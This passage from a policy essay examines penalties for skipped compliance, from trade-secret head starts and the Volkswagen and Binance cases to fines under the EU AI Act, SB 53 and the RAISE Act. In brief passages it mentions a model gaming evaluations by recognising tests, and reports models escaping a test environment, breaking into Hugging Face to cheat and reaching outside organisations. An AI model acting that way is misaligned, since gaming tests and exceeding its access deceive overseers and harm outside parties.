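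The plaintiff also has to separate its damages by secret. *Left with Nothing but an Injunction* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a trial court's decision to cancel a $75 million jury award to Trinseo, a chemicals company. Trinseo had calculated its damages for ten stolen secrets together, but the jury found that the defendants had misused only four and had no way to work out what those four were worth. TAOS's first award failed partly for the same reason.

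A regulator could make this mistake with a developer that skipped several tests. Suppose the tests would have taken four months, two months and one month, and the developer could have run them all at the same time, so skipping them gave it a four-month head start. If a court decides that the law required only the two-month test, the head start shrinks to two months, and a regulator that had estimated only the value of a four-month head start might recover nothing.

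### Keeping the violator off the market

A court can also cancel a head start directly by ordering the firm to stay off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken. In *Hyde v. Huffines* (1958), the Texas Supreme Court refused to lift such an injunction when a patent application made the secret public. Lifting it then would have let the violator start ahead of competitors who were only just learning the secret.

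In the example at the start of this section, an injunction from January 1 to May 1 would remove the whole $240 million gain, and nobody would have to estimate it. If the court didn't act until March 1, the firm would already have had two unlawful months on the market. The court could then keep the firm off the market until July 1, so that it lost two lawful months to offset the unlawful ones.

An injunction works even against a developer with no profits to hand over, and it stops the developer from collecting users and data during the head start. It also takes an untested model out of use, while a fine leaves the model on sale. In the two-firm race, each firm rushed partly because it feared losing the later market to a rival that had rushed. If an authority could immediately stop every untested release, firms would no longer have that reason to rush.

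Owners of trade secrets seem to value injunctions highly. IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025) reports that a medical-device company won $452 million from a jury but later accepted $59.4 million and a permanent injunction. The company may also have doubted that it could collect the full award.

But an injunction has to come quickly. TAOS asked for one after its 2015 trial, and the judge refused because any head start was years in the past. An AI developer's lead may last only a few months, so a court would have to act within weeks. Taking a widely used model off the market would also disrupt the businesses that had built software on it. The court could reduce the disruption by barring only new customers, but the developer would then keep some of its gains.

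In the Motorola case, the trial judge thought a worldwide injunction during the pandemic would be too disruptive, so he instead ordered Hytera to pay a royalty of $80.32 on each future radio. A royalty suits a lasting lead because it is paid as sales happen, so the court doesn't have to forecast them. But Hytera had already started redesigning its radios, and it paid nothing on the new ones. In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025), Judge Martha Pacold found that the new radios were still built on what Hytera had stolen, and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. AI developers replace their models much faster than Hytera replaced its radios, and may train each new model on what users typed into the last, so a royalty order would have to cover a model's successors from the start.

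Courts disagree about whether a firm can face both an injunction and a bill for avoided costs. *Injunction, Modified* (600 Camp, 2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit told the trial judge in the Tata case to narrow his injunction because Tata had been ordered to pay what lawful development would have cost, and so could keep using what it had built. In July 2026 a judge in a Ninth Circuit case, *Comet v. XP Power*, warned that this approach would let a thief "buy a license" (Fenton, *Not So Readily Ascertainable*, 2026). The judge was writing separately, so the opinion isn't binding, and the court itself reversed a $40 million verdict over a faulty jury instruction. The worry is stronger for AI, where a developer that could pay the $5 million it had saved and keep selling its model would have bought permission to skip the test very cheaply.

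### When nobody knows what the test would have found

The length of a skipped evaluation is easier to establish than the time Intersil would have needed to copy a sensor, because the developer's test plan or the law may state it. But skipping a four-month evaluation gives the developer a four-month head start only if the model would have passed.

Suppose the model had a 60% chance of passing the test, a 30% chance of showing a fault that would take another eight months to fix, and a 10% chance of showing a danger that ruled out release. If the model earns $30 million a month for two years and the developer gains no lasting market share, the gain depends on the test result as follows.

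| Result of the skipped test | Chance | Head start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60% | 4 months | $120m |
| Fault that takes 8 months to fix | 30% | 12 months | $360m |
| No lawful release | 10% | All 24 months | $720m |
| Average | | | $252m |

A penalty based on the planned length of the test would take $120 million, less than half the average gain. The shortfall is larger for a developer that privately expects the test to find problems. If it puts the three chances at 30%, 40% and 30%, its average gain is $396 million. Developers have the most to gain by skipping tests they expect to fail, so a penalty based on planned length falls furthest short for the models that most need testing.

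The light sensor case suggests a better approach. The court looked at how far behind Intersil really was, rather than assuming it would have worked as fast as a competent rival. A court could similarly start with the planned length of the evaluation and add time based on the developer's record, such as how often its earlier models failed their first test and how long the repairs took.

A legislature could also presume a head start of, say, twelve months, and shorten it to the test's planned length if the model, exactly as released, later passed that test. A developer with a safe model would then have a strong reason to run the test even after release, and one that refused would pay for the full year.

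## Volkswagen and Binance: handing over the gains of skipped compliance

Volkswagen sold diesel cars rigged to pass pollution tests, and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, let people trade without verifying their identities. Both firms grew for years while they avoided the checks, and both later had to hand over sums that authorities described as their gains. Such a penalty can take a firm's profit without reducing its lead, and even if it does both, it may not change how rivals behave. Each of these effects therefore needs separate evidence.

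### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Cleaning up the exhaust needs extra equipment and can use more fuel. Volkswagen's engineers instead wrote software that recognised an official test from clues such as the car's speed and a steering wheel that never turned. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. (An AI developer could cheat in a similar way if its model behaved well only when it recognised an evaluation.)

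The cheating lasted from mid-2007 until 2015. Regulators missed it for years because they ran a predictable test in a laboratory. A small project at West Virginia University found it by testing cars on ordinary roads, with funding from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. In 2014 the team reported that two Volkswagens had far exceeded the limits while a BMW mostly met them.

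For more than a year, Volkswagen answered American regulators' questions about its older cars by blaming technical faults. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after the regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models for sale.

### The German fines

In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion, one of the largest fines that German authorities had ever imposed on a company (Cuddy, 2018, *VW fined €1 billion by German prosecutors over diesel emissions scandal*). Volkswagen accepted the fine and announced that €5 million of it was punishment and the other €995 million removed the economic benefit from 10.7 million cars.

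The split comes from Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences. German law has no criminal liability for companies, so the prosecutors relied on an administrative offence, the failure to supervise the engine developers properly. The Act caps the punishment for a negligent offence of this kind at €5 million, however large the company. But it also provides that a fine should exceed the economic gain from the offence, and authorities can go above the cap to achieve this.

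The prosecutors did not publish a calculation of the €995 million. Fortune (2016) reported during the investigation that prosecutors were looking at the advantage Volkswagen had gained by using software instead of costly exhaust filters. That sounds like the avoided cost that the EPA's BEN model calculates.

The final figure works out to only €93 per car. If compliant equipment would have cost €300 more per car, Volkswagen saved €3.2 billion. The prosecutors may have had good reasons for a lower number, though outsiders can't tell. German courts generally deduct a firm's costs when calculating its advantage, and some of the cars needed only cheap repairs.

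An estimate based on equipment costs would also leave out the profit from extra sales. With better exhaust controls, the cars would have been more expensive to buy or run, and some buyers would have gone elsewhere. If one buyer in ten had done so, and Volkswagen made €1,000 on each of those cars, the extra profit would have been €1.07 billion, more than the whole fine.

Even if the gain was exactly €995 million, the fine was only 1.005 times that amount. By Becker's condition, such a fine would deter a firm only if the chance of punishment was at least 99.5%.

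The fines on Volkswagen's subsidiaries were divided in the same way. Volkswagen (2018) announced that Audi was fined €800 million in October 2018, of which €5 million was punishment. Porsche was fined €535 million in May 2019, of which €4 million was punishment. Together with Volkswagen's own fine, these came to €2.335 billion, and all but €14 million of that removed economic advantage. A government bill of 2020 would have let courts fine the largest companies up to 10% of their revenue, but it lapsed the next year.

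### The American penalties

The United States took far more money over far fewer cars. In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $15.3 billion over about half a million cars, or roughly $30,000 each. Most of this went to buying cars back and compensating their owners, and much of the rest to cutting pollution and building chargers for electric cars. Volkswagen agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, according to TFLcar's *Volkswagen Fined $1.2 Billion By German Prosecutors for Emissions Cheating*. Most of the American bill therefore depended on the cost of remedying the harm and had little to do with Volkswagen's profit.

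By 2020 Volkswagen put the total cost of the scandal at about €31 billion, including recalls and lawsuits. The gain-based part of the three German fines was about 7% of that.

Volkswagen almost certainly lost money by cheating. Even if its true gain was €3 billion, three times the prosecutors' figure for the parent company, the expected cost of a €31 billion bill would exceed that gain for any firm that put its chance of being caught at 10% or more.

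Volkswagen may have cheated because nobody there expected such a large penalty. The company said in 2016 that the largest comparable American fine until then had been the $100 million that Hyundai and Kia paid in 2014, over about 1.1 million cars. That is about $91 a car, less than almost any saving on equipment. Volkswagen had a legal interest in making this comparison, because investors were suing it for not warning them sooner. Even so, a huge penalty deters only firms that expect it, and firms can predict a penalty more easily if the law ties it to a gain they have already estimated.

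### The checks that Binance skipped

A cryptocurrency exchange that serves Americans must register with the US Treasury, verify its customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in 2017, and by 2018 it was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. But it hadn't registered, and most of its customers could trade after giving only an email address. It never reported a suspicious transaction, though the Treasury later counted well over 100,000 that it should have reported, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2024).

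In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers, and it opened a separate exchange for them. The block on the main site was a pop-up that asked visitors to click a button to certify that they weren't American. Customers who withdrew less than two bitcoins a day could skip identity checks. Staff had a written policy for helping large American customers open new accounts that hid their location. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023).

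Binance had about 11,000 "VIP" customers, who brought in 70% of its trading revenue, and about a third of them were American. If the American VIPs traded as much as the others, they brought in about 23% of trading revenue. This is consistent with Zhao's estimate at the time, reported in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, that the whole US market made up 20% to 30% of potential revenue.

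In a chat in September 2019, Zhao wrote that if Binance had blocked American users from the first day, it would not be "as big as we are today". He added that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Blocking them would have meant losing their fees and also the revenue from what he called the network effect. Traders prefer an exchange with many other traders because they can buy and sell quickly at a good price, so each large American customer made Binance more attractive to everyone else.

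Prosecutors concluded that he had weighed the cost of the checks and the customers they would drive away against the chance of getting caught. An AI developer deciding whether to skip an evaluation would face much the same calculation, including the possible loss of early customers who help attract later ones.

### Pricing Binance's gain

Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay the US government $4.3 billion. The *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2023) lists three components.

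| Component | Sum | How it was set |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | $1.612bn | Fees from American users |
| Forfeiture | $0.899bn | Value of trades between American and Iranian users |
| Criminal fine | $1.805bn | 20% below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines' range |
| Total | $4.316bn | |

Only the first component resembles Binance's gain. It may overstate the profit from American users, since the plea documents describe the sum as fees, before costs, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* calls a nearly identical figure profit. Fees and profit may be close for an exchange, because handling one more trade costs almost nothing.

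The second component is the money that customers exchanged, most of which never belonged to Binance. If Binance charged both sides its standard fee of 0.1%, it earned about $1.8 million from the Iranian trades, and this part of the forfeiture was about 500 times that amount. Unlike the SEC's disgorgement, forfeiture can exceed net profit.

The fine started from a guideline range whose low end must have been about $2.26 billion. Binance got 20% off for partial cooperation and improving its controls. It didn't get a larger discount because it was slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of meetings where executives discussed American law.

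The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives such as futures, also ordered Binance to disgorge $1.35 billion in gains and pay a penalty of the same size. Together these were nominally twice the gain, but the CFTC credited all of the criminal forfeiture against the disgorgement, so the disgorgement didn't increase what Binance owed. The CFTC also credited up to $500 million of other penalties against its own penalty. The Treasury announced a $3.4 billion penalty that overlapped with the others. Adding up the agencies' headline figures would therefore count some of the same dollars several times.

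Binance's $4.3 billion penalty was about 2.7 times the fees it collected from American users. If those fees were the whole gain, the penalty would deter a firm that had at least a 37% chance of being punished. At the 25% chance used in earlier examples, the penalty would have needed to be $6.4 billion.

But by Zhao's own account, the fees were not the whole gain. Binance also earned money from customers elsewhere who came because the Americans were there, and the forfeiture left that out. If those earnings came to $2.7 billion over five years, the entire penalty only matched the gain. Binance is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so it's hard to say whether the true figure was higher or lower.

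Binance also had the use of the money for years, but the forfeiture equals the fees without interest. If Binance earned the fees an average of three years before it paid, and its capital cost 10% a year, the forfeiture fell about $530 million short of what the fees were worth to the company.

### The founder and the monitors

Zhao owned Binance, so much of the gain was in the value of his shares. American law allowed the court to fine him $500,000 plus his profit from the offence. He and prosecutors agreed to recommend a fine of $50 million, which prosecutors called a small fraction of his wealth. He also owed the CFTC $150 million, but the $50 million could count towards that. He had to resign as chief executive and stay out of management until three years after a monitor started work, but he did not have to sell his shares.

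Prosecutors asked for three years in prison for Zhao, arguing that a light sentence would lead others to believe it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission. In April 2024 the judge gave him four months, and in October 2025 President Trump pardoned him. The pardon didn't return the company's money, but it makes the personal risk look smaller to other founders tempted to skip compliance.

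Binance accepted a three-year monitor for the Justice Department and a five-year monitor for the Treasury. The monitors were supposed to make sure it kept up its new identity checks and reported suspicious trades, including old ones it had ignored. Binance also had to leave the American market completely. By September 2025, according to Bloomberg, the company was negotiating with the Justice Department to end that department's monitoring early.

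Monitoring an AI developer that had skipped an evaluation could be useful because it raises the chance of catching the next violation. This matters more in an industry where a firm releases a new model every few months than in one where it breaks the law once. A monitor who leaves early is less likely to catch later violations.

### Market position after the penalties

Binance's share of the market fell sharply in 2023, but mostly before it pleaded guilty. CCData, a research firm, put its share of spot trading (buying and selling coins for immediate delivery) at about 55% at the start of the year and about 34% in September. Analysts attributed the drop mainly to the end of a fee-free bitcoin trading promotion in March and to lawsuits by the CFTC that month and the SEC in June. At the end of the year, a few weeks after the plea, Binance's share was still between 30% and 35%.

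Binance therefore seems to have lost few customers because of the plea itself. The plea may have reassured some, since the settlement allowed the exchange to keep operating (InvestmentNews, *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty*, 2023). The lawsuits probably did more damage while their outcome was unknown, but it is unclear how much more, because the free trading ended within days of the first lawsuit.

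Binance has regained much of its lost share. EconoTimes' *Binance's Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026) reports that, by the data firm CoinGecko's figures, Binance had 42.7% of spot trading on the ten largest exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, up from 38.7% in the second. Trading on the ten exchanges fell by 14% between the two quarters, which implies that Binance gained share because its volume fell by only about 6% while its rivals' fell by about 20%.

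Then hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance on October 29, 2026. Kaiko, another data firm, found that Binance's market share fell from about 48% before the attack to 42% in the week to November 3, according to Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026). Kaiko and CoinGecko count different exchanges, and neither series is directly comparable with CCData's figures for 2023. Traders can leave within days when they fear for their money, but they seem to have had no such fear when Binance admitted to years of crime.

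Binance promised to compensate the victims of the hack, whose losses were larger than its entire $4.3 billion penalty in 2023. It said it had frozen about $3 billion of the affected assets (The Straits Times, *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders*, 2026), so the final cost may be much lower. Still, the penalty probably did not badly weaken Binance, since the company could make such a promise three years after paying it.

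Binance kept its lead after a short dip, but it's harder to show that it still leads because of the violation. Zhao thought in 2019 that American customers had been essential to its growth, and the busiest exchange tends to stay the busiest. However, low fees and a wide choice of coins could also explain its position in 2026. A court could have started from Zhao's own words, but would still have struggled to estimate how much the lasting lead was worth.

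Volkswagen's case is less clear because the cheating never gave it a lead in the whole car market. In 2016, the year after the scandal broke, it overtook Toyota to become the world's largest carmaker. It did lose the business it had cheated to win. It stopped selling new diesel cars in the United States, where they had been about a fifth of the Volkswagen brand's sales. In Europe, diesel's share of new cars fell from about half in 2015 to just over a third in 2018, but that hurt every company that made diesels, including any that hadn't cheated. The German fines didn't cause either change, because regulators and buyers had turned against diesel before the first fine.

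### What rivals did

British government tests in 2016 found no other carmaker using software like Volkswagen's, but nearly all the diesels tested polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler later paid to settle American claims about hidden software in their diesels. Those cars were already on sale when Volkswagen's scandal broke, so they show that the problem was wider than one company, but not whether Volkswagen's punishment deterred other carmakers.

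Some of the rivals had also been cooperating with it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler reported the cartel and paid nothing.)

Emissions from new European diesels fell steeply after the EU began to require road tests in 2017. The timing suggests that carmakers were responding to a test they could no longer easily cheat on. The scandal helped build support for strict road tests, but the EU had started planning them years earlier, so it is hard to credit the penalties even for this drop.

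For cryptocurrency exchanges, the evidence is limited to a few dates. On August 10, 2021, US authorities announced a $100 million settlement with BitMEX, an exchange that had also skipped customer checks. Ten days later, Binance announced that all its users would have to prove their identity. Binance may have been responding to its rival's punishment, but it had also known since December 2020 that it was under investigation itself, and regulators in several countries had started warning the public about it. By February 2022, it had verified only 30% to 40% of its customers, and it let existing customers trade without proof of identity until that May.

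KuCoin, a smaller rival, started checking new customers' identities in July 2023, less than four months after the CFTC sued Binance. But by then KuCoin had learned that prosecutors were investigating it too. OKX, another large exchange, admitted to violations that lasted into early 2024, after Binance's guilty plea. If these firms were watching Binance, its legal troubles weren't enough to make them comply promptly.

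Both pleaded guilty in early 2025, and their penalties were smaller multiples of the fees they had earned from Americans.

| Exchange | Fees forfeited | Total criminal penalty | Multiple of fees | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $1,612m | $4,316m | 2.7 | 37% |
| KuCoin | $184.5m | $297m | 1.6 | 62% |
| OKX | $420m | $505m | 1.2 | 83% |

KuCoin forfeited 100% of its fees from American users, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. The CFTC relied on this in deciding not to seek disgorgement as well, and settled for a $500,000 penalty. It's reasonable not to take the same gain twice, but an exchange that looked at all three cases would see penalties shrinking towards one times the gain. OKX has since gained the most from Binance's hack, with its share rising from 11% to 14%.

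Better evidence that fines can influence other firms comes from American paper mills. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) that in the year after a state fined a mill for polluting water, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Mills that had not paid a fine improved nearly as much as the one that had.

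The mills' fines were tiny compared with Binance's, but the mills had to measure their discharges and report them to the regulator every month. A manager who heard about a neighbour's fine therefore knew that the regulator already had the same kind of figures for his own mill. KuCoin and OKX had filed no such reports and could still hope to escape notice.

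## The penalties in AI safety laws

A developer with OpenAI's revenue that skips a safety evaluation risks a fine of up to about $1.5 billion in the European Union and up to $1 million in California. The European fine could cancel the gain from a month's lead if the authorities catch enough violations. The California fine is less than the $5 million cost of the evaluation in the running example, so skipping it would save money even if the developer were certain to be fined.

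### The duty to test in the EU

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It adds duties for the most capable ones, which it treats as posing a "systemic risk", for instance to public safety across the EU. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and test them adversarially, which means trying to make them misbehave. Developers should do this in particular before a model first goes on the market, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the act's preamble.

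Skipping the test is therefore a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. Punishing a developer for too short a test is harder, because the act doesn't specify a length. A developer that tested for a week could argue that a week was the state of the art.

The duty also applies only to models on the European market. A developer could keep its head start outside Europe without breaking the act by releasing an untested model in the United States, testing it over the next three months and then launching it in Europe.

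Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that revenue was below €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model.

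The previous year's revenue can be far below current revenue for a company that grows as fast as OpenAI. If the act means the year before the decision, as EU antitrust law does, a later decision could allow a larger fine. The maximum for a fine imposed in 2026 would be about $390 million, based on 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. If OpenAI's revenue for 2026 comes to about $35 billion, the maximum in 2027 would be about $1.05 billion. It would reach $1.5 billion only after a full year at the current annual rate of $50 billion.

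### Does the gain count?

Article 101 doesn't list the developer's gain among the factors for setting a fine. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the developer has made.

The gain does appear in Article 99, which covers AI systems (products such as chatbots that run on a model). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided, directly or indirectly" among the factors that can raise or lower a fine. The word "indirectly" might let an authority count customers who stay after the head start has ended.

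Until recently, national authorities would have applied most of Article 99. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also enforces the rules for most systems whose developer made the underlying model. ChatGPT is such a system, so the gain could affect a fine over ChatGPT itself. But the duty to run evaluations applies to the model, so a fine for skipping one would most naturally come under Article 101, which the Omnibus didn't change and which doesn't mention the gain.

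The omission may matter less than it seems. EU antitrust law also lists only gravity and duration as factors in setting fines, yet the Commission's 2006 guidelines allow it to raise a cartel fine above the gain when it can estimate the gain. The Commission could adopt a similar guideline for AI, since Article 101 requires fines to be "dissuasive". But under either article, the fine for breaking these duties can't exceed the 3% cap, however large the gain.

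The Omnibus also lets the AI Office impose a daily charge on a developer that ignores certain orders about its AI systems, up to 5% of average daily revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $6.8 million a day. By the earlier estimate, a month's lead is worth $250 million to $1.1 billion, or about $8 million to $37 million a day. Paying the charge could therefore be cheaper than obeying, at least until the office added an ordinary fine.

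### Keeping a model off the European market

*Article 93* gives the European Commission non-financial powers, letting it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised this possibility on September 11, 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A developer that refuses commits a further violation, but the maximum fine for that is again 3% of revenue.

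The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fining model developers. It also lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, by keeping a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight.

Like the injunctions in trade-secret cases, such an order could cancel a head start without anyone having to estimate its monetary value. A missing evaluation report might be enough for the prima facie finding. Urgency is harder to show, because the Commission must point to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest without the results of the skipped test. But it can run its own tests, and the regulation lets it demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and as much access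 as the developer's own staff have.

An order of this kind would affect only European sales. Suppose Europe accounts for a quarter of what a developer gains from a month's lead. If the Commission blocks the model for the month that testing should have taken, the developer still keeps about $190 million to $830 million from the rest of the world. To remove the whole gain, the block would have to last much longer than the lead, and a block that long might be hard to defend as proportionate.

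Neither a withdrawal nor a recall can do much about an open-weight model. People who have downloaded it can keep running it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law about catastrophic risk. The text in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as the risk of a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages these risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments under that framework.

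The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, but a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, publishes a false statement or fails to report an incident (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If the framework promises a three-month evaluation, skipping it is a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to three months.

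According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. They also let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, though the state's emergency office receives confidential summaries.

SB 53's penalty does not depend on how much the violator gained. California's general unfair competition law may offer a way to recover that gain. It lets the attorney general treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and, since 2024, ask a court for disgorgement. Using it this way for a breach of SB 53 is untested, and a developer would surely argue that the legislature chose SB 53's $1 million figure on purpose.

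New York also ended up with a weaker law than its legislators first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York punishes a developer for breaking its own promise to test, without considering what the developer gained.

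### A penalty based on training costs

California's legislature earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and to undergo an independent audit every year. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so skipping a test on a harmless model might not have qualified.

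An authority can estimate training cost from the market price of cloud computing, without guessing what would have happened had the developer complied. A fine based on training cost also works against a developer that has no profit. But training cost doesn't measure what the developer gained by being early. A model that cost $1 billion to train could bring a penalty of $100 million for a first violation, whether it came out a week or a year early. At a 25% chance of punishment, the penalty needed to offset a one-month lead was $1 billion to $4.3 billion. For a penalty of 10% of training cost to reach that range, the model would have to cost $10 billion to $43 billion to train.

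### US federal law

No federal statute requires frontier developers to run safety evaluations, and the White House Accord of September 2026 has no penalties. On September 24, 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily fine rises with the length of the head start gained by cutting corners, but the maximum for a 30-day month is only $7.5 million per violation.

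Federal action could also remove the state penalties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### The maximum penalties in days of revenue

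At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, $5.7 million an hour and $95,000 a minute. Dividing each maximum penalty by these figures shows how quickly OpenAI would earn it.

Under Becker's condition, a penalty starts to deter when the chance of punishment reaches the gain divided by the penalty. For the European fine and the lower estimate of the gain from a month's lead, that threshold is $250 million ÷ $1.5 billion, or about 17%.

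| Maximum penalty | Sum | Time to earn it | Chance of punishment needed, lead worth $250m | Lead worth $1.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue | $1.5bn | 11 days | 17% | 73% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | 11 minutes | impossible | impossible |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3m | 32 minutes | impossible | impossible |
| Schatz-Warner bill, one violation for 30 days | $7.5m | 79 minutes | impossible | impossible |
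| SB 1047, first violation, $1bn training cost | $100m | 18 hours | impossible | impossible |
| SB 1047, repeat violation, $1bn training cost | $300m | 2.2 days | 83% | impossible |

The European fine is the only one in force that could offset the gain from cutting corners, but the table assumes the maximum fine, which the Commission rarely imposes. Its fine on Google over Android was less than half of what the antitrust cap allowed. If it imposed half the maximum for a skipped evaluation, or $750 million, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 33% to offset the lower estimate of the gain, $250 million. Even a certain fine of that size would not offset the upper estimate. If the fine were based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, even the maximum would need a 64% chance of punishment to offset a gain of $250 million.

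California could in principle add up the penalties for several violations. Reaching an expected penalty of $250 million would take 250 violations if punishment were certain, or 1,000 if each had a 25% chance of being punished. A developer that skipped one evaluation and then described it falsely might have committed two or three violations.

The state laws may still influence developers in other ways. A developer publicly found to have broken its safety promises might lose business customers, and a lawsuit would give the attorney general access to its internal documents. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but they depend on how customers and journalists react, and Binance's customers hardly reacted to its guilty plea.

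### How alleged breaches have come to light

Neither the EU nor California is known to have fined a developer under these laws, but the allegations give some idea of what outsiders can detect.

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group could easily find the alleged breach by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, but the framework's vague wording made the breach hard to prove.

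The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mills counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1.

The AI Office's first investigations concern two incidents that the developers themselves acknowledged. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according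 to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' original report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exemption would protect a developer whose model causes harm during a test, but it shouldn't protect one that releases a model without testing it, since the release brings the model under the act. The first cases still involve developers that were running evaluations, which is awkward because a developer that runs fewer tests has fewer accidents to report.

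Incident reports are also a weak way to find skipped tests. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The legislature narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A skipped test isn't an incident, so a developer would have nothing to report until something went wrong.

Whistleblowers are more promising, since the public learned about OpenAI's shortened testing from people who talked to a newspaper. California forbids developers from preventing covered employees from reporting a violation or a danger to the public. Someone who reports through a large developer's internal channel gets monthly updates on the investigation, and whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, as the law firm Steptoe notes. But the legislature removed contractors from these protections, and developers often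 hire outside experts to test their models. Those experts may be the first to notice that testing time has been cut from three months to a week. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints, and companies that build products on other developers' models.

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the office gained its powers, according to Stan. That may be enough to notice when a developer skips a test, because leading developers probably release only a few dozen major models a year between them. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of its release. The office can quickly check whether a report exists, but finding out whether the evaluation was thorough could take as long as running it again. The chance of punishment may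 therefore be well above 17% for a developer that skips a test completely and well below it for one that cuts the test short.

### Deleting the model

The FTC has sometimes ordered a firm to delete its model rather than pay money, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The reasoning is that a model built from unlawfully obtained data is itself a gain from the violation, so the firm shouldn't keep it.

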